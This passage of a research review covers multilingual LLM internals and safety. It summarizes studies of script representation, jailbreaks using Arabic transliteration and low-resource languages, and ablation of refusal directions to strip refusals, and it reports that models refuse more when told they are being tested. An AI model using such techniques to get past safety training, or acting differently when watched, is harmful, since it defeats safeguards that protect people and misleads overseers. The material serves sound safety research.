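Here *p* is a language's share of the total. The method selects units with low entropy, such as one active almost only on Hindi, and discards those equally active in every language, which have the highest possible entropy.

Verma and colleagues selected one set of units for text in its native script and another for romanized versions of the same sentences. They compared the sets by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of units the sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For example, two sets of 100 units with a similarity of 0.3 share about 46 units.

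Similarity was mostly below 0.3 between native and romanized text, and near zero between romanized text and English. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, neuron overlap peaked at about 0.3 around layer 9 of 16, while feature overlap stayed low throughout. Shuffling the words of a sentence left a higher overlap, about 0.6. Verma and colleagues conclude that romanized text occupies a subspace separate from both the native script and English.

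They argue that this separation isn't a sign of poor understanding, because the larger models could translate romanized text into English. Their scores, which measure how close a translation is to a human reference, support this much better for some languages than for others:

| Language | Llama 3 8B: native script | Llama 3 8B: romanized | Gemma 2 9B: native script | Gemma 2 9B: romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
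| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Bengali | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

Russian fits the argument well, but the low scores for Bengali, Urdu and Japanese suggest that the models often failed to understand those romanized sentences. Part of the difficulty may come from the spelling. Verma and colleagues used a rule-based converter to produce two romanized versions of the text, one with accent marks and one without, and the converter's spellings can differ from what people type.

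They suggest that script changes may weaken safety by sending a request through different internal units, but they did not test this.

### How models choose which script to write

Gurgurov and colleagues studied what determines which of two scripts a model uses to write Hindi. They tested two Llama 3.1 models and two Aya Expanse models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

They first compared the internal values for native and romanized versions of the same Hindi and Arabic sentences. In Llama 3.1 8B, the values for the two versions grew less alike with depth, and a probe could tell them apart almost perfectly in late layers but hardly at all in early ones. The early result is hard to explain, since the two versions use very different tokens. In the Aya models, the probe could tell them apart well at most depths.

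They then subtracted the average vector for one script from the average for the other and added the resulting vector at every layer while the model generated its answer. Adding a moderate amount usually switched the script of the answer and largely kept its meaning. Although they computed the vector from Hindi and Arabic alone, it also turned answers in Russian, Greek, Thai and other scripts into Latin letters.

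A handful of late attention heads control much of which script the model answers in. Gurgurov and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B romanized Hindi prompts and replaced the outputs of five heads, in layers 20 to 30, with their values from the Devanagari versions. Replacing them throughout the answer produced Devanagari for all 70 test prompts. Replacing them only at the first token worked 36% of the time, and replacing the outputs of five random heads never worked. Doing the reverse with the same five heads switched 77% of answers to Latin letters. Silencing the top ten heads switched 20% of answers to native-script prompts into Latin letters, but never switched answers to romanized prompts into native script. They conclude that Latin script is something like a default.

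The experiments show that a model can change the script of its answer late in processing without changing much of the content. They don't show that it reads both scripts equally well, and they included no harmful requests.

### Whether the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Saji and colleagues tested whether a concept survives a change of script, while Verma and colleagues selected units because they distinguish between languages. That method would have tended to leave out a unit that represents tea in every language and script. Low overlap among the selected units is therefore compatible with a shared representation of meaning elsewhere in the model.

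Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared all the active features instead, using Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Karne ran 30 sentences, with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence for each, through five Gemma 3 models. The features for the same sentence in the two scripts had a Jaccard similarity of 0.58, against 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. Paraphrases within one script averaged 0.54, so changing the script altered the features slightly less than rewording the sentence did.

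Model size matters too. In Karne's test, the similarity between scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model (270 million parameters) to 0.65 in the largest (27 billion), while the similarity between unrelated sentences fell from 0.42 to 0.21. Verma and colleagues also found more overlap in the 8-billion-parameter Llama (0.25) than in the 1-billion one (0.11), though they emphasize that both figures are low.

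Serbian is also an unusually easy case. Both scripts are common, and each letter has a near-exact counterpart in the other script. Romanized Hindi has many competing spellings and probably much less text in most training data. Karne's result may depend on both scripts being plentiful, so it may not extend to rare romanizations.

Layer depth explains some of the remaining difference. *LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) compared English prompts with translations into five languages. The similarity of their internal values rose sharply in the early layers, stayed high in the middle and fell near the end. This pattern fits the late separation of scripts found by Gurgurov and colleagues and the small peak in the middle layers found by Verma and colleagues.

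The results are therefore largely compatible. A capable model seems to recover much of the same meaning from common words in either script, while other units still track the script. How fully it does this for rarer words and spellings is uncertain. For refusal, it matters whether the signal for harm depends on the shared part of the representation or the part tied to the script. None of these experiments can settle that, so none supports the stronger claim that romanization destroys a model's representation of harm.

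### Which language a mixed sentence resembles

A mixed sentence can be compared with its equivalent in either language. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, measured which of the two a mixed question resembles more. They paired 955 factual English questions with versions in nine other languages. Some mixed versions kept the English grammar and borrowed words from the other language, as in an English question with a book title in Korean. Others kept the other language's grammar and borrowed English words.

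For each version, they averaged the vectors over the words of the question and compared the averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Even unrelated questions have very similar vectors in these models, so they corrected for this background level μ:

corrected similarity = (similarity − μ) ÷ (1 − μ)

anchor bias = corrected similarity to the English version − corrected similarity to the other-language version

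Suppose μ is 0.90, and a mixed question has a similarity of 0.95 to the English version and 0.94 to the Korean one. The corrected values are 0.5 and 0.4, so the anchor bias is +0.1, a slight lean towards English.

The table gives averages over ten models, with the bias taken from the upper half of the layers. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, on a scale of 0 to 100.

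| Question | Anchor bias | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| English | | 14.8 |
| English grammar with words from the other language | +0.25 | 11.3 |
| Other language's grammar with English words | −0.32 | 8.7 |
| Other language | | 6.7 |

The models' internal values are biased towards the language that supplies the grammar, and the models answered better when the bias was towards English. Part of the bias comes from vocabulary, because questions with English grammar also contained more English (59% of tokens, against 40% in the other questions). Among questions with a balanced share of each language, the difference in bias shrank by more than half in the two models tested, but did not disappear.

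A further test suggests that vocabulary determines which language the bias favors, while word order affects its strength. When Park and colleagues rearranged English questions into Korean-like order without changing the words, the bias fell from 1.00 to 0.65, still well on the English side. For Korean questions in English-like order, it moved only from −1.00 to −0.88.

Romanizing the Hindi also widened the difference in bias between questions with Hindi grammar and those with English grammar, from 1.08 to 3.74 across 49 mixed Hindi–English questions. Most of the change came from the questions with Hindi grammar, which leaned further towards Hindi once romanized. Latin letters alone evidently don't make a model treat Hindi as English, which agrees with Verma and colleagues' findings.

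To test whether the lean affects answers, Park and colleagues changed it. In the last 30% of the layers, they blended the vector at each non-English token with the average vector of the English tokens in the same question:

new vector = (1 − α) × old vector + α × English average

The blend α ranged from 0.05 to 0.75 and was larger for questions that leaned away from English. F1 on mixed questions rose for all 13 models tested, by 0.14 to 1.73 points. The method also helped when one model had to answer in Korean or Spanish, so the gain doesn't come only from making English output easier.

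This is causal evidence that the lean contributes to worse answers, but the effect is small compared with the drop of 3.5 to 6.2 points caused by mixing. On Mistral 7B, blending in a random direction raised the score by 0.43 points, nearly as much as the 0.53 from the real direction. Park and colleagues also found average gains on questions about longer mixed-language conversations, but they did not test refusal. Trying the same intervention on harmful mixed-language prompts, with harmless ones for comparison, could show whether moving the internal values towards English restores refusal.

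### How far comprehension falls

Mixing languages usually lowers comprehension when the starting point is English. When the starting point is a language the model knows poorly, it often raises it. Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Mix*, found both effects in tests of reading, general knowledge and logical inference. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet replace nouns in English questions with nouns from Arabic, French, German or Chinese, and then did the reverse with English nouns. For Arabic, the accuracies of four of the models, in per cent, were:

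| Model | English | English with Arabic nouns | Arabic | Arabic with English nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54 | 47 | 37 | 45 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 56 | 49 | 40 | 48 |
| ALLaM 7B | 58 | 55 | 51 | 52 |
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 47 | 35 | 48 |

ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, lost and gained the least. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell only from 70% in English to 66% or 67% with foreign nouns. Replacing about a fifth of the words at random lowered scores roughly as much as replacing nouns by grammatical rules, so unnatural switching doesn't explain the loss.

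The tests involved no harmful requests, but they suggest one reason why a mixed prompt might draw more harmful answers than the same request in a low-resource language. The English words could help the model understand the task without restoring the refusal signal to the same degree. Yoo and colleagues found that two-language mixtures succeeded more often than single-language prompts, which is compatible with this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

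Newer models also score lower on mixed-language questions. Park and colleagues sent their questions to three larger models through online services. F1 fell from 28.4 in English to 20.8 on mixed questions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 20.0 to 16.9 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 19.6 to 17.7 for GPT-5.4-mini. All three scored even lower when the whole question was in the other language.

A model can also understand a mixed-language prompt but answer in the wrong language. Tamo and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B its instructions in English and the question in another language. Its accuracy on a general-knowledge test was 60.5%, compared with 51.8% when everything was in one language, but the share of answers in the intended language fell from 45.2% to 8.4%. Retraining only the final layers, 3% to 5% of the model's parameters, raised that share above 98% without lowering accuracy. Solving a task and choosing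 the language of the answer are thus partly separate inside the model. Refusal might be similarly separate from understanding, but Tamo and colleagues did not study refusal.

### The Arabic transliteration study of 2024

Unlike the studies of representation and comprehension, Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi*, did test safety. They translated 520 harmful requests from the public set AdvBench into Arabic and converted them into formal transliteration, which uses accented Latin letters, and into the spelling that young Arabic speakers use in chats, with and without digits. They sent every version to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, both long since superseded, and sorted the answers by hand. The results in per cent were:

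| Model | Form of the request | Refused | Misunderstood | Only translated or converted | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Arabic script | 95.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| | transliteration | 35.8 | 28.7 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| | chat spelling, no digits | 32.3 | 46.4 | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| | chat spelling, digits | 17.1 | 61.0 | 18.5 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Arabic script | 99.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
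| | transliteration | 90.2 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| | chat spelling, no digits | 60.8 | 32.9 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| | chat spelling, digits | 44.8 | 52.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

On GPT-4, transliteration lowered the refusal rate by 59 percentage points but raised the rate of unsafe answers by only 10. In most cases where GPT-4 stopped refusing, it misunderstood the prompt or only translated it. A study that counted every non-refusal as a success would have reported a success rate of 64% instead of 12%.

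The conversion to Latin letters may itself have caused some of the misunderstandings. Arabic script normally leaves out short vowels, and Al Ghanim and colleagues replaced its letters one for one, so the word for "pen" became *qlm*. People who type Arabic in Latin letters usually add the vowels, as in *qalam*, which gives a model more information about the word.

Al Ghanim and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to connect specific words with specific responses, so a change in spelling could break the connection. They based this on odd patterns in the answers. At least 14% of Claude's refusals of transliterated requests cited copyright, though the requests had nothing to do with it. The same happened with a harmless request for a blog post about friendship. The researchers traced the pattern to certain ordinary verbs and nouns, and guessed that a filter might be involved. Without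 access to either model's internal values, they could not check whether learned word associations, a filter or something else was responsible.

Al Ghanim and colleagues also tested a defence in which they instructed GPT-4 to convert each transliterated request to ordinary Arabic and translate it into English before answering. Refusals rose from 36% to 83%, and unsafe answers fell from 12.1% to 0.8%. GPT-4 could apparently recover the meaning of many requests that it had not refused at first, much as Qwen3 did when it reasoned about broken-up English words. But the researchers did not report how GPT-4 handled harmless requests under the same instructions, so some of the extra refusals may reflect greater caution towards all transliterated text.

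## The refusal direction outside English

The studies that compared scripts and languages inside a model used harmless text, so they can't show whether the refusal signal persists across languages. Two other studies, covering 17 languages in total, measured this signal directly as a direction in the residual stream. In most of these languages, the models used nearly the same direction as in English, yet in some they refused far less often, possibly because a request shifts the activations along that direction but not far enough.

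### Computing, removing and adding the direction

Researchers compute the refusal direction from two sets of prompts in the same language, one harmful and one harmless. They record the residual stream at one layer and one token position, usually a template marker just after the user's message, where the model has already read the whole request. One can think of each recorded vector as a sum:

vector = part common to all prompts in the language + part that goes with refusal + remainder peculiar to the prompt

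Averaging over a hundred or so prompts largely cancels the remainders. The common part is the same in both sets, and harmless prompts have little of the refusal part, so subtracting one average from the other leaves roughly the refusal part:

*r* = average vector for harmful prompts − average vector for harmless prompts

This assumes that the sets differ only in whether they call for refusal. If the harmful prompts also ask for essays more often, *r* reflects that difference too. Researchers therefore check *r* by changing the model's internal values along it and observing how the answers change.

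Dividing *r* by its length gives a vector *u* of length 1, and the dot product *x* · *u* measures how far a vector *x* lies along the direction. Ablation removes this component, while addition increases it:

ablation: new *x* = *x* − (*x* · *u*) *u*

addition: new *x* = *x* + α*r*

Here α sets the strength. Researchers ablate the direction at every layer and token position, but they need to add it at only one layer.

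Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers. English harmless prompts average (1, 2) and harmful ones average (5, 5), so *r* = (4, 3). Its length is 5, which makes *u* = (0.8, 0.6). The harmless average lies 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2 along *u*, and the harmful average lies 7 along it. Suppose also that the model refuses whenever a prompt's value along *u* is above 5. A real model has no such sharp threshold, but to refuse, its refusal words must still score higher than the alternatives.

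A harmful request in another language produces the vector (3, 3.5), which differs from the harmless average by (2, 1.5), exactly half of *r*. This difference has a cosine similarity of 1 with *r*, but the vector's value along *u* is only 4.5, so the model answers. Adding 0.2*r* raises the value to 5.5 and restores the refusal. Ablation, by contrast, turns both English averages into the same vector, (−0.6, 0.8), so nothing in this tiny model then distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones.

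A request can also fall short because all prompts in its language are shifted along *u*. If every prompt in a language, harmful or harmless, lies 3 lower along *u* than its English version, the harmful average reaches only 4, even though harmful and harmless prompts are as far apart as in English. The subtraction removes this shift from *r*, so comparing the two languages' refusal directions would not reveal it.

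### One direction or several

As Ifebi and colleagues recount, Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that ablating a single direction made chat models answer harmful English requests they would otherwise refuse. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless ones. The result held in 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters.

Later work found that refusal depends on more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions with gradients instead of averages. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions where any positive mixture of the directions also controls refusal. They call such a set a cone.

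Perpendicular directions may not work independently, because later layers can mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one direction, the model's activity along a perpendicular one also fell in the later layers. They then searched for directions that are unaffected when the others are ablated, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these together weakened refusal further, which suggests that they belong to different mechanisms. But the search optimized every direction toward the same target answers, and the researchers note that this may have kept it from finding fully distinct ones.

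They also found that the average-based direction contains more than refusal. Ablating it lowered Gemma 2 2B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 55.8 to 47.8. Ablating a direction from the gradient search, which penalized side effects, lowered the score only to 51.4.

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model can't perform. Most pairs of directions in Gemma 2 9B had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 had much the same effect on how often the model refused. At the strength reported for Gemma, it refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93%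 to 100% of those it should answer. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited the law or said it didn't understand.

Joad and colleagues explain this with features from sparse autoencoders. The 11 kinds of refusal share a small core of features, and each also has its own. Ablation gave less uniform results. On a pool of all 11 kinds, removing the direction for any single kind usually ended fewer than a quarter of the refusals, but removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 ended 70% to 87%, depending on the model.

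Given these results, experiments in other languages that use a direction computed from one set of English prompts may miss parts of the refusal mechanism. If adding the direction brings refusals back, the model hasn't necessarily become better at detecting harm, because the same change can make it refuse almost everything. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues found a separate direction for harmfulness, so a weak value along the refusal direction doesn't prove that a model has missed the harm.

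### Fourteen languages, one direction

To test whether the direction is the same across languages, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, used Google Translate to put English prompts into 13 other languages. They tested each language with 572 harmful requests. WildGuard judged whether each answer was a refusal, working from an English translation where necessary. The success rate is the share of answers that it judged compliant (in per cent):

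| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Spanish | 2.4 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| French | 2.3 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Italian | 2.6 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Dutch | 3.0 | 16.1 | 1.7 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Polish | 9.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
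| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

Yoruba's success rate is very different from those of the other languages. Among the others, the amount of available text doesn't fully predict the success rate. Llama complied more often in Japanese and Korean, which have plenty of text, than in Thai.

Poor translation may partly explain the Yoruba figure. Wang and colleagues translated the prompts back into English and scored how closely they matched the originals in meaning, out of 100. Yoruba scored 72, compared with 82 to 91 for the ten other languages they report.

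They then ablated the English direction in models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. Compliance rose sharply in all the languages. Gemma 2 9B already complied with 57% of the Yoruba requests, and even there ablation raised compliance to 87%. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in every language where the model normally refuses. The Yoruba direction transferred poorly, though somewhat better in Gemma, which refused Yoruba requests more often than the other models did.

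Adding the English direction instead lowered Gemma's compliance, to 0% in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. German and Thai directions gave similar results.

The directions from different languages were nearly parallel. Their cosine similarity was highest around layer 12 in Llama, layers 15 to 19 in Qwen and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma, close to the layers from which the researchers had taken them. Their similarity explains why a direction from one language works in another, although it doesn't show that the same neurons produce the direction in each language.

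The way they chose prompts limits what the parallel directions can explain. Before computing a language's direction, Wang and colleagues scored each harmful prompt by the probabilities of the first word of the reply:

refusal score = log(total probability of refusal words) − log(total probability of all other words)

The refusal words were specific to each language, such as *Ich* in German. A prompt scores about 2 if the model gives refusal words a total probability of 88%, and below zero if it gives them less than half. The researchers dropped every harmful prompt with a negative score, so the directions describe requests that the model was inclined to refuse. They show that refusal in Thai works much like refusal in English, but provide little evidence about the Thai requests that the model answered.

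### Whether poor separation explains the failures

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts. In English, the two form distinct clusters in the model's internal values. In other languages the clusters are closer together, and harmful prompts that the model answered lie between them. This resembles the two-dimensional example, where the request moved in the right direction but stopped halfway.

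They measured the separation with silhouette scores. For each prompt, let *a* be its average distance to the other prompts in its own cluster and *b* its average distance to those in the other cluster:

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) ÷ the larger of *a* and *b*

If *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, the score is 0.33. A score near 1 means tight clusters far apart, and one near 0 means that they overlap. The averages over all prompts, at the layer that gave the refusal direction, were:

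| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Korean | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Thai | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| German | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

English has the best separation on all three models and nearly the lowest compliance, as the explanation predicts. The other languages don't fit the explanation well. On Llama, Yoruba scores 0.32 and German 0.22. Going down the Llama column from Yoruba to German, the model complied with 83%, 29%, 10%, 12% and 3.5% of harmful requests, so it mostly refused less in the languages with better separation. Yoruba also has the best separation after English on Qwen, but it has the worst on Gemma.

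Wang and colleagues explain the Yoruba result by saying that its harmful prompts form a compact cluster, which raises the silhouette score even when the two clusters are close. That is plausible, since a small *a* raises the score. If so, the score is an unreliable measure of the distance between the clusters, which their explanation depends on, in German as well as in Yoruba.

Silhouette scores also don't measure where the clusters lie. If every Yoruba prompt moved the same distance away from refusal, the distances between prompts would stay the same, and so would the score, but the model would refuse less. The score also counts separation in directions that have no effect on refusal. A better test would measure each prompt's value along *u* and check whether it predicts the model's answer to that prompt.

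Another experiment in the study comes closer to this. In six languages, the researchers subtracted the average internal vector of refused harmful prompts from that of answered ones. Subtracting this difference from the vectors of answered prompts reduced compliance from 100% to between 0% and 25%. Adding it to the vectors of refused prompts made the models answer 20% to 100% of them. The position of a prompt's vector therefore affects whether the model refuses the prompt. The experiment doesn't show why prompts in some languages end up in the wrong position, and it didn't include Yoruba.

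### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Anastasiia Ivanova repeated the experiments with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. A common scale sorts languages into classes from 0 (least data and fewest tools) to 5. Belarusian is in class 3, the same as Thai. Bashkir and Tajik are in class 1, below Yoruba in class 2.

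The model's compliance rates (25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik) count every answer that WildGuard didn't class as a refusal. Ivanova also reports an attack success rate of 16% for Belarusian, so about a third of the compliant answers in that language apparently didn't count as successful attacks.

High starting rates make ablation hard to interpret. A language at 92% can rise by only 8 points, so a direction that has no effect still leaves a high compliance rate. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the available room, or headroom, each ablation used up:

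Δ = (compliance after ablation − compliance before) ÷ (1 − compliance before)

For the English direction applied to Bashkir, compliance rose from 0.879 to 0.977. The rise of 0.098, divided by the headroom of 0.121, gives a Δ of 0.81. A rise that looks small is therefore most of what was possible. The full set of values, some of them calculated here from the published rates, is:

| Direction from | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
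|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The English direction worked in every language tested, and the Belarusian one worked in almost all of them. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had no useful effect even on their own languages. Removing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse more Bashkir requests, with compliance falling from 88% to 72%. One likely reason these two directions failed is that the model refused so few requests in Bashkir and Tajik that there was little data for computing them.

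Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree and that directions from languages with very weak refusal don't reliably work on any target. The Tajik direction is a partial exception, since it used up 63% of the headroom in Belarusian. Values for Bashkir and Tajik prompts need caution because their headroom is small, and in Tajik a change of one percentage point in compliance moves Δ by about 0.12.

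Adding the English direction only partly restored refusal. Compliance fell from 0.24 to 0.01 in Belarusian, but only from 0.88 to 0.41 in Bashkir and from 0.92 to 0.43 in Tajik. Even so, more than half of the answers in Bashkir and Tajik became refusals without any new training, which supports the view that the model has a working refusal mechanism that these requests fail to trigger. The requests it still answered may have needed stronger steering, or something besides this direction may also be missing.

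Both transfer studies report the effect of adding a refusal direction only for harmful prompts. Joad and colleagues found that adding such a direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so the restored refusals may reflect general caution. A convincing test would measure how often the model refuses harmless Bashkir and Tajik prompts under the same change.

Silhouette scores support the separation explanation better here than in the earlier study. English scored 0.356, Belarusian 0.169, Yoruba 0.085, Tajik 0.065 and Bashkir 0.046, and compliance rose in nearly the same order as the scores fell. The Yoruba score is much lower than the 0.29 that Wang and colleagues found in the 7-billion-parameter model of the same family. Model size or the choice of layer and token position could explain the difference.

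The similarity between refusal directions also depends on the layer. At layer 30, which gave the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it (cosine similarity of about −0.01). The similarity was higher around layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and layers 20 to 25 for Tajik. Measuring at layer 30 could therefore make the refusal signal in these languages look weaker than it is at other layers.

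Translation is another weak point. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of any of the three languages, checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident in the Bashkir. Some requests may have gone unrefused because they lost their harmful meaning in translation.

### Refusal in five Indian languages

Refusal isn't always weaker outside English. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, compared English with Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada on four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They were mainly interested in whether models behave differently when told that they are being tested, but their baseline, with no mention of a test, gives a useful comparison of languages. It includes 199 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in each language. The figures are refusal rates in per cent, with harmful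 prompts before the slash and harmless ones after it:

| Language | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen2.5 72B | Sarvam-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.9 / 1.0 | 80.9 / 1.5 | 75.9 / 2.5 | 82.4 / 1.5 |
| Hindi | 79.9 / 2.5 | 76.4 / 3.5 | 78.9 / 7.0 | 80.4 / 4.0 |
| Bengali | 76.4 / 3.5 | 70.4 / 4.5 | 78.4 / 7.0 | 79.9 / 8.5 |
| Tamil | 74.9 / 4.0 | 64.8 / 5.0 | 59.8 / 9.0 | 80.4 / 4.5 |
| Telugu | 91.5 / 12.5 | 66.8 / 5.0 | 64.3 / 15.0 | 76.9 / 3.5 |
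| Kannada | 93.0 / 14.5 | 63.8 / 6.5 | 65.8 / 11.1 | 77.9 / 6.5 |

In 13 of the 20 combinations of model and Indian language, the model refused harmful prompts less often than it did in English, and in the other seven it refused them more often. Gemma refused harmful prompts more often in all five languages, by 21 points in Kannada. In all 20 combinations, the model refused harmless prompts more often than it did in English.

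Poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts fits the Qwen3 results better than a uniformly weaker push towards refusal. If the two kinds of prompt lie closer together, more harmful ones fall below the refusal threshold and more harmless ones rise above it. A uniformly weaker push can't produce this pattern, because it would lower refusal of harmless prompts or leave it near zero. Gemma's results in Telugu and Kannada look more like a shift of the whole language towards refusal. Its refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts differed by about 79 points in these languages, compared with 71 in English, so it distinguished the two kinds at least as well. Garg and colleagues did not measure internal values, so both interpretations are guesses about the mechanism.

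The grading may account for some of the extra refusals. The main grader, Gemma 4 31B, counted any answer with no substantive help as a refusal, so a confused reply to a harmless question could count as one. A native speaker agreed with only 79% of its Telugu labels, and in every disagreement the grader had labeled the answer a refusal and the speaker had not. Telugu refusal rates are therefore probably too high. Agreement in the other four Indian languages was 93% to 96%.

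The models could also refuse more harmful requests in these languages than they did by default. When they were given a note that the conversation was a safety test, refusal of harmful prompts rose by 14.4 points in the Indian languages and 10.6 points in English, which closed the gap between them. Refusal of harmless prompts in the Indian languages rose much less, from 6.9% to 11.3%, so the models must have been able to tell many harmful prompts from harmless ones. A strong push along the refusal direction, by contrast, made models refuse almost everything.

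Differences in the languages and models tested probably explain much of the contrast with Bashkir and Tajik. Each of these Indian languages has tens of millions of speakers, the models are larger, and Sarvam-M had extra training for Indian languages. A low refusal rate in a language with very little data doesn't imply a low rate in every language other than English.

### From translated prompts to mixed ones

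Both transfer studies used fully translated prompts, each in one language and its usual script. Neither these studies nor Garg and colleagues tested code-switched or romanized text. In the attack paper *Safety Targeted Embedding Exploit via Refinement*, Cahyono (2026) reports that open models' harmful answers to code-switched prompts are associated with a weaker signal along the refusal direction.

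Results from fully translated prompts may not hold for mixed ones. The English words in a mixed sentence could push the model's activations more strongly towards refusal than a full translation does. Romanized text might behave differently again, since Park and colleagues found that mixed questions with Hindi grammar leaned further towards Hindi when the Hindi was in Latin letters. Researchers could test this by writing the same harmful and harmless requests in English, Hindi, everyday Hindi–English and romanized Hindi, and measuring how far each one lies along the English refusal direction.

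## Whether the model misses the harm or sees it and does not refuse

A model may fail to refuse a harmful request because it did not detect the harm, or because it detected the harm but this had too little effect on its reply. Papers on mixed-language prompts often cite mismatched generalization to explain their results, but that explanation is compatible with either cause.

### What mismatched generalization leaves open

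*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two ways safety training fails. The first, competing objectives, occurs when a prompt sets a model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. The second, mismatched generalization, occurs when a model can read a kind of text that its refusal training never covered.

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 32 harmful requests written in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. They sorted the responses by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear ones. GPT-4 answered 34% of the requests and refused the rest. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, and 91% of its responses were unclear, which Wei and colleagues attribute to its inability to read such complex inputs. A model has to understand a form of text before it can give harmful answers to requests written in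 it. They therefore expected larger models to have more gaps of this kind unless developers also broadened safety training.

Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' weights and describe their confirmation as indirect. Missing the harm and failing to act on it would call for different remedies. A model with no representation of the harm would need training on harmful text of that kind, while a model that already has one might need only a stronger link from it to refusal.

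### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for signals of harmfulness and refusal at two token positions in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The first was the last token of the user's message, and the second was the last of the template markers that follow it, where the model starts its reply. The model has read the whole request at both positions.

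When Zhao and colleagues removed the markers that follow the user's message, refusal of harmful requests fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, from 100% to 85% in Llama 2 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. Part of the refusal signal therefore seems to form after the message ends.

To see what each position holds, they compared a prompt's vector with two averages:

score = similarity to the average refused harmful prompt − similarity to the average answered harmless prompt

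If the cosine similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is +0.2, which means the prompt lies closer to the refused harmful ones. The useful cases are prompts that the model handles wrongly, because for these a score that tracks harm would have the opposite sign from one that tracks refusal. At the end of the user's message, harmful prompts that the model answered mostly scored above zero, and harmless prompts that it refused mostly scored below. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed. The earlier position seems to reflect whether a request is harmful, and the later one whether the model will refuse it.

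Part of the reversal may come from the choice of prompts. The models refused nearly all overtly harmful requests in normal use, so Zhao and colleagues used a dataset with subtler requests for the later position. For the earlier position, they could use overt requests that the models answered once the markers were gone. An overt request is likely to score as more harmful at any position.

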